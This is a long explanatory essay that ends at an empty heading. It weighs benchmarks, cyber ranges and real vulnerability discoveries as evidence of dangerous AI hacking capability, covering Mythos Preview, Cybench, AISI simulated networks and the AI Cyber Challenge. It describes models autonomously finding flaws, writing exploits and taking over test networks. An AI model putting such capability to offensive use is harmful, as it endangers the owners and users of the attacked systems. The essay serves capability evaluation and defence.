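# Real-World Discoveries and Benchmarks as Evidence of Dangerous AI Cyber Capability

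## Vulnerabilities, exploits and what counts as evidence of danger

The cyber capability of an AI system is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and computer networks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gained much of this ability as they got better at reading and writing code. Two kinds of evidence can support a claim that a model has become dangerously good at hacking. One is a test score, which counts how many of a fixed set of hacking tasks the model completes in a closed environment. The other comes from outside tests and consists of flaws that a model found in software people actually use, rankings on sites that pay for such finds, and attacks. Both kinds are easier to interpret if you know what happens to a software flaw between its discovery and its use in an attack.

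### The life of a flaw

Suppose hundreds of programs, including a messaging app and a hospital's system for storing scans, use the same free software library to open image files. Code added to the library eight years ago uses a number from each image without checking it, so an image with a bad number makes the library malfunction. The library has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) covers weaknesses that someone could exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which means reading, altering or blocking things they have no right to. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the library's maintainers don't know about it.

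A security researcher, a criminal or an AI model might then find the vulnerability. A model on its own only produces text, so it works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. The harness lets it open files, run the library and see what breaks. A harness can be simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one used at the AI developer Anthropic. It put a program and its source code in a sealed-off container, gave the model a one-paragraph request that amounted to asking for a security vulnerability, and ran many copies of the model, each starting from a different file. A result always depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can make the same model look stronger.

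An honest finder writes to the maintainers and attaches a proof of concept, in this case an image that crashes the library. The maintainers then triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. They may reject the report because, for example, they can't reproduce the crash or no outsider could supply the bad image. Otherwise, they write a patch, and both sides usually keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready.

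Around the same time, an authorised organisation, often the software's own maker, assigns the flaw a CVE, an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The record may credit the finder. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisation needs reasonable evidence that the flaw exists and must expect it to become public. Neither a fix nor a demonstrated attack is required. If fifty programs contain the same flawed code, they share one CVE. A CVE count is therefore a count of accepted flaws, and it does not alone measure how hard they were to find or what an attacker could do with them.

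The maintainers may also publish a GitHub Security Advisory. GitHub gives each advisory its own identifier, a GHSA. These advisories may or may not overlap with CVE records, according to Dependency-Track's *GitHub Advisories* documentation, so adding the two lists together risks counting some flaws twice.

Once the flaw is published, criminals can try to exploit it before the hospital installs the patch, which may take months. During that time, a criminal who wants the hospital's scans doesn't have to discover the flaw, because it is already public. Security people call a flaw that is public but still unpatched on some systems an N-day.

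### Finding, exploiting, attacking

The criminal still needs an exploit, a working input or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. The researcher's crashing image falls well short of that. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that somebody can reach or reproduce a bug. Turning a crash into control of a machine is a separate and often harder job.

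A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Carlini and colleagues were testing, found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that is among the most thoroughly tested software in existence. The researchers rated the vulnerability below critical severity and judged that it would be challenging to turn into a functioning exploit. The gap was clearer in the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. When the researchers asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Anyone who judged the models only by the vulnerabilities they found would have greatly overestimated Opus 4.6's ability to write working exploits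 and missed most of the improvement in Mythos Preview.

An attack takes more than an exploit. The criminal still has to get the image onto a hospital computer, avoid setting off alarms, move to other computers and find the scans. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network to measure this kind of sustained work. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

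Attackers can also skip the early stages by using someone else's exploit for an old flaw, or by using no flaw at all. In *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, says that criminals who can impersonate an employee's boss or an IT worker already have a way in, and that a model that finds vulnerabilities does little to stop them. Skill at finding vulnerabilities is therefore only part of the danger, and some attacks don't require it.

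### What a claim of danger asserts

To call a capability dangerous is to claim that the system could seriously help an attacker who had access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical document published with the model's announcement, says that the model's skills "could, if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation". "Could" leaves open whether the model would attack anyone unprompted, which is a question about its behaviour. "If broadly available" makes the danger depend on who has access, and "accelerate" implies a comparison with what attackers can already do.

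How much a model helps depends a good deal on the attacker. It saves some time for an expert who would have written the exploit anyway, but it may give a beginner an exploit they could not have written at all. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a serious exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. This is an anecdote, with no figure for how many such attempts failed, but it is evidence about what the model adds for people without security training.

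Some sceptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, discusses this argument. A few weeks without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because criminals take time to adopt a tool, developers block some requests and defenders patch. Nor does serious harm show that a model is highly capable, since a skilled gang can do great damage with a mediocre one.

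### Successes and denominators

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Its main strength is that the number of attempts is known, not just the number of successes. The AI Security Institute reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, averaged over five runs under a fixed computing budget, so anyone can compare that figure with another model's. However, the tasks may not resemble real work. The institute's simulated networks had no defenders on duty and lacked protective software that real companies often run, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have raised an alarm. The institute concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

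Real-world discoveries have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to benchmarks. A zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, is a real flaw in software that people use. The one that Anthropic publicised most had been there for 27 years. A model also cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published, which is largely why Carlini and colleagues turned from benchmarks to zero-days. But reports of these discoveries usually leave out how many programs the model searched without finding anything, how many runs it took, what they cost, and how much experts steered the model.

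Unusually, some figures are public for the search that found the OpenBSD flaw. It took about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues add that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. The public has no such figures for most of the thousands of other vulnerabilities that Anthropic says the model found.

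Field results often omit the number of false alarms. Experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, calls that figure impressive but incomplete, since it leaves out how often the unfiltered model flags sound code as broken. This objection holds for flaws that no tool can check, but it is weaker for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, because software can confirm those automatically. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were real.

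### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain model can find serious flaws in well-tested software, unaided and at modest cost. The developer then announces a spectacular find. Such an announcement is very likely if the model has this ability, say 90%, but it is also fairly likely if the model lacks it, say 60%, because a large enough search guided by experts will usually find something worth announcing. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to 4, and the reader's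 confidence rises from 20% to about 27%.

Suppose instead that the developer had named five programs in advance and reported a serious flaw in every one. A capable model might do that half the time, and an incapable one perhaps one time in twenty. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and confidence rises to about 71%.

These probabilities are invented, and people disagree about them in real cases. But the arithmetic shows that an astonishing find can be weak evidence of danger if the public would have heard of some such find whether or not the model was dangerous. The same is true of benchmarks. If a model could score highly without being any use against a defended network, a high score has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that the model is dangerous to such networks.

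### The dispute of April 2026

These questions drew attention beyond specialists on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cyber skills, and added that its own policy on release thresholds had not required it to withhold the model. It gave access, for defensive use only, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of this scheme, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, with at least one in each of the major operating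 systems and browsers, and warned that the fallout if such capabilities spread "could be severe".

Some independent observers accepted the reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Others thought the announcement was marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the view of the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else" and that a large fraction of his fellow professors considered the model more or less what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called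 it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world.

A company with something to sell is more likely to make a dramatic announcement whether or not its claim is true, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. But Anthropic also turned away paying customers, which a company with nothing to worry about would be less inclined to do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suggested that the company may simply have lacked the computing power for a general launch, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Anthropic had been suffering frequent outages and limiting customers' use at peak times. If Andreessen was right, Anthropic gave up few sales by holding the model back, and its decision is weak evidence of danger.

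Inspecting the vulnerabilities would have been the natural way to settle the matter, but outsiders could examine hardly any of them. More than 99% were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For now, they have published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed reports and exploits, which commit them to showing the originals within 135 days of notifying the software's makers. A fingerprint can prove that a document existed in April, but not how many failed attempts preceded it or whether an older model would have found the same flaw.

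*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that by June Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to paying customers. Epoch AI had also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure about vulnerability discovery. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations had risen to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and nobody had run the older models on the same budget.

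## Capture-the-flag suites and simulated networks

Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which come from competitions where teams of hackers solve security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a secret string, the flag, behind one or more vulnerabilities, and teams score points by finding and submitting it.

### How a task works

Researchers at Stanford University turned 40 capture-the-flag puzzles into *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test for AI models. Each task has a short description of the goal, starter files and a program that checks the answer. In one task, the model must attack a website whose login requires a one-time password. The model can read a copy of the site's code, but that copy contains a dummy flag. The real flag is on a separate server where the site is running, so the model has to carry out the attack as well as spot the weaknesses.

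The model writes a command, the harness runs it inside a sealed-off container, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a model that finds every weakness but gets the last command wrong scores the same as one that finds none. To measure partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% on these questions, but captured only 17.5% of the flags when it worked without them.

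CTFs appealed to laboratories and governments largely because software can grade them. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often has only a short time to study a new model, so it committed early to automated tests. It skipped the question-and-answer tests with graded answers that were common in 2023 and commissioned its own CTFs, then adapted public ones as well. Public CTFs also give testers a human standard of difficulty, because people have already competed on them.

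### School puzzles and expert tasks

InterCode-CTF, one of the earlier suites, takes its puzzles from a Carnegie Mellon University competition for high school students. The people who built it needed 3.5 minutes per puzzle on average. NYU CTF Bench uses university-level puzzles from a competition run by New York University students. Its difficulty ratings are informed guesses, because they are the points the organisers gave each puzzle before anyone had competed.

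Cybench draws on four professional-level competitions from 2022 to 2024 and rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Most professionals would need longer, since these are the fastest team's times. The times also depend on who entered, so a 50-minute task from one competition is hard to compare with a 50-minute task from another.

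In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with at most 15 turns per attempt. The best model solved 7 tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own CTFs into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview scored 73% on that tier a year later. The suite isn't public, so outsiders can't rerun the tests, but models are less likely to have been trained on its solutions.

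### One attempt or many

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.5% is a pass@1 score, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. Testers also report pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. That gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. The chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed. If the first mistake will get the attacker caught, the single-attempt success rate (pass@1) matters more.

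The formula holds for a single task but gives badly wrong results when applied to the average score of a whole suite. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had had a 17.5% chance of solving every Cybench task, three attempts would have raised its score to about 44%. When Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts, its score stayed at 17.5%, because it could solve a few of the tasks but not the others, and retrying made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, where the formula would have predicted 33%. Weak models often keep failing the same tasks, so a pass@1 score alone is a poor guide to how they would score with more attempts.

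### What a perfect score proves

Cybench scores rose from 17.5% to 100% in about a year and a half. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, TakeOverBench (a website that tracks benchmark results), and *Section 3* (an online summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's system card). Their test set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Model | Cybench score | Source |
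|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | 38% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | *Section 3* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | *Section 3* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | *Section 3* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | *Section 3* |

The last four scores are pass@1 on 35 of the 40 tasks, because Anthropic's infrastructure could not run the other five. However, the Opus 4.6 score may not be pass@1. AI World, a news site, describes it as about 100% on pass@30 and Mythos Preview as the first model to reach 100% on a single attempt. The difference matters because a model that solved each task only one time in six would still have a pass@30 above 99%. In both accounts, Mythos Preview's perfect score is for single attempts.

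Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 10 times on each of the 35 tasks, and it succeeded in all 350 trials. If its true failure rate on these tasks were f, the probability of 350 successes in a row would be (1 − f)^350, which falls below 5% once f passes roughly 0.9%. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, the model fails these tasks less than about 0.9% of the time.

The evidence is much thinner for new tasks. Ten attempts at one puzzle reveal little about a different puzzle, so the relevant sample is 35 tasks. The same calculation with 35 in place of 350 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of between 8% and 9%. A model that fails one in twelve tasks of this kind would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Even this limit assumes that the 35 tasks are a fair sample. If Mythos Preview had failed all five of the missing tasks, it would have scored 87.5% on the full suite. The results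 set no limit on the failure rate for harder tasks, because the suite doesn't contain any.

A test is saturated when the top models all score close to 100%, and it can then no longer show which is stronger. In 2026, some people mistakenly believed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI attributes partly to saturated benchmarks. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

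### Simulated networks

A CTF challenge usually tests one skill, while an attack on a company requires many skills in sequence. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, its success rate would be 72%. High scores on separate puzzles therefore don't guarantee success in a whole attack, though these figures are only rough because real attackers can retry many steps.

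AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities. One is "The Last Ones", the company network on which Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 attack steps. AISI gives the model initial access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in. Counting completed steps is more informative than recording a pass or fail. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in April, never finished the attack but averaged 16 steps.

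Results on the range depend heavily on how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, a model is allowed to use. AISI allowed 100 million per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The Cybench tests of 2024 capped most models at 8,000 tokens per turn for 15 turns, or 120,000 in all. A low score may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

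McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined this effect on seven benchmarks. Two were AISI's own: a set of 71 CTFs, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones. Larger budgets substantially improved performance on the cyber tests. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a comparison at a small fixed budget can hide much of the progress from one model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. Such a curve shows what attackers could do with either a little money or a lot.

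*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for both the earlier version and GPT-5.5. Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance.

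The stronger evidence of improvement comes from "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 runs. The first version had failed, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not treat the failure as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### Zero Energy

AISI had planted vulnerabilities in both of these ranges for the model to find, and both had few defences. It has since built harder ranges, and on December 1, 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, a simulated research company called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol,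 an older OpenAI model, never did.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. By the same calculation as for Cybench, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22% on this network. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation.

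The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded in every run, so the range now separates them only by time and cost.

AISI gave the models only an objective. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This weakens the old objection that ranges only measure whether a model can follow a route someone planned for it.

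Other objections to the test remain. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. I expect a defended company would be harder to break into than Zero Energy, but nobody has published a test that shows how much harder.

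### Time horizons

AISI also combines its narrower cyber tasks into a measure it can track over the years. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the model's 80% time horizon.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth from a little under threefold a year to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

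Saturation is part of the difficulty, because a suite can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the uncertainty for both models as very wide because they had saturated the tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the February estimate also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of what AISI allows on its harder CTFs. The horizons therefore probably understate what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens. The direction of the trend is clear, but I would not rely much on the exact doubling time, or use it to predict when a model will be able to attack a well-defended network.

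### Live competitions

A model can also enter a live competition. The puzzles are new, so the model is much less likely to have seen the solutions, and it attempts the same puzzles as some of the world's best human teams. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

Ranking a model against competing teams is a more demanding comparison than using Cybench's solve times, which come from competitions that had ended before anyone tested a model on them. But a single ranking is a noisy measure. GPT-5 finished 25th, just behind the team ranked third in the world and just ahead of the one ranked seventh. Teams of that standard don't normally finish 24th and 26th, and they may have had a bad weekend or sent only some of their members, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 was about as good as the world's fifth-best team. The rank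 also depends on which event the testers chose to report, and competition tasks are puzzles designed with a flag to find, unlike real systems.

### What CTFs are still good for

The best reason to keep CTFs is that they can rule out ability in weak models. If a model can't solve isolated puzzles that take people ten minutes, it is very unlikely to carry out a long attack that requires many such skills in a row. The 2024 Cybench results, for example, gave little reason to fear that any of the eight models could break into a well-protected company on its own. Developers release many models and can't run each of them on an expensive range, so cheap tests are useful. They also help track freely downloadable models, which trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests in 2025. The institute has since found a narrower gap.

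A model's failure on a task is convincing evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. Five failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. Scores also depend on the harness. Zhang and colleagues found that changing how Claude 3.5 Sonnet issued its commands raised its score from 17.5% to 20%, while the same change lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%.

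A model that fails alone may still be useful to a person. Given the smaller questions as guidance, GPT-4o solved a task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes, almost five times as long as any task it solved without them. A skilled attacker could supply similar guidance. Failing a CTF is therefore decent evidence that a model can't attack by itself, but weaker evidence that it can't help someone else attack.

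High scores are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTFs can be effective proxies for real hacking, and some of their tasks involve vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue. But they also checked that every task had a working solution, so there is always something to find, and capturing the flag confirms that it has been found. Someone searching a well-tested program has no such assurance, and may spend a week on code that contains no exploitable flaw.

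*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports one model's results on three kinds of test. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 well-defined, single-skill challenges at least once. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attack workflows, its average success rate was 59%. On FrontierCyber, which requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, which Irregular calls elite.

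The first of these figures slightly overstates the model's ability, because it counts any success in repeated attempts. Even so, the drop from single-skill tasks to real systems is large, and the 20 out of 22 alone would have led readers to expect a much better result. Progress on realistic tasks is also fast, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 14% on the easy real-system challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for this model. The same may be true of human solve times as models improve.

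## Benchmarks built from planted and past vulnerabilities

Capture-the-flag puzzles are designed to be solved and are usually small. Programs that people rely on can run to millions of lines, almost all of them harmless. To test a model on such programs and still be able to grade its answers, researchers can either insert their own flaws into real software or rebuild a program as it stood just before a known flaw was fixed.

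### Planted flaws

Someone who has hidden 100 flaws in a program can calculate what share of them a tool found, which is impossible for the program's natural flaws because nobody knows how many there are.

Planting flaws by hand is slow. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to automate it. The system runs a program on an ordinary file and tracks where each byte of the file goes. It picks out bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, then adds code that corrupts memory whenever those bytes hold one particular value. Ordinary files almost never contain that value, so the program still handles them as before. Each planted bug comes with a file that triggers it, which proves that the bug is real. The team put thousands of bugs into eight programs this way.

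Injected bugs differ from the mistakes programmers make, which are more often missing checks in code that does something useful. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They ran eight fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes, on 20 programs with injected bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers found many of the injected bugs but none of the 50 natural, CVE-listed bugs in the same programs. The injected bugs tended to lie close to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach anyway. Newer injection methods had made the bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than natural ones.

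A tool's score on automatically injected bugs is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real flaws it would find. Language models may have a further advantage on these bugs because they can read the source code, where a comparison with an arbitrary number looks out of place.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, relied mostly on handmade flaws for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition between systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the organisers modelled most of the flaws on historical ones but wrote them afresh so that no language model could have seen the answers. A few flaws were unrealistic backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest.

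Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges built from 24 open-source projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The semifinal counts below come from DARPA (2024), and the final counts come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
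|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These are totals for all the teams together, and no single system found 54 flaws.

The count of unplanted flaws has grown since. Zhang, Park and colleagues report 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, says that specialists hired to check the findings reproduced 27. But a reproducible bug isn't always a security flaw. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Some of the other bugs had been fixed before the specialists examined them, and OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had already found one. The number of new flaws that mattered for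 security is therefore below 27, but Woeste doesn't say by how much.

The systems found real flaws as well as planted ones, in the same week and with the same budget, and every team found at least one real flaw. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to real software, because systems that found only planted flaws might have been picking up on something artificial about them. It doesn't show that the systems would find 86% of real flaws. The 25 they found would be 83% of the total if the 10 projects contained 30 undiscovered flaws, but 5% if they contained 500.

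It is also unclear how much of the 86% required AI. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the same challenges under laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching. The better evidence for AI is the 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed and at least one team's system found. For 15 of those, the system was given the recent code changes to examine, which greatly narrowed the search.

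The teams' scores are an even weaker measure of skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. But the systems in second and third place largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project filled about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system ran out of memory early on, after submitting more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a team that reliably ran standard techniques and did nothing else would have finished in the top three.

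### Rebuilding old flaws

Historical flaws are realistic because programmers made them by accident, but the answers are often public. Five benchmarks built from such flaws appear regularly in discussions of dangerous capability.

Two benchmarks are fairly small and consist mainly of web software. CVE-Bench (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities. BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the Stanford group that made Cybench, uses 40 flaws in 25 systems. Companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws.

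*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues), a harder test later built by many of the same researchers, has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws, all in V8.

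The five differ in how much they tell the model and in what it has to achieve.

| Benchmark | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | A running web application, with or without a description of the flaw | Any one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading private files |
| BountyBench | A system's code, plus details of the flaw for exploiting and patching | Separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching |
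| CyberGym | Source code and a short description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version and not the fixed one |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description and the fix itself | Up to 16 steps, ending with running the attacker's own code |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code to fetch a hidden flag, by way of the intended flaw |

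CyberGym shows how such a task is made. OSS-Fuzz tests each project daily and records when a known crash stops happening, which means one of the previous day's changes fixed it. The researchers found the fix by binary search, testing a version halfway through the day's changes to see which half contained it and repeating this until one change was left. They had a language model turn the programmer's note on the fix into a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The model under test receives the description and the unfixed code, which has a median length of 387,491 lines. It writes an input, runs it, reads the result and tries again.

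Software grades the attempt by running the model's input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program. If only the unpatched version crashes, the input almost certainly triggered the intended flaw. If both crash, either the input triggered a different flaw or the fix was incomplete.

In CyberGym, a model only has to crash the program to succeed. In ExploitGym, the model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into control of the program, which the criminal in the image-library example still had to do. ExploitBench gives the model the fix because attackers who target N-days often have it.

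BountyBench also scores patches, which are harder to grade than crashes. Zhang, Park and colleagues had two AI tools patch the flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% from one tool and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause.

### How models score

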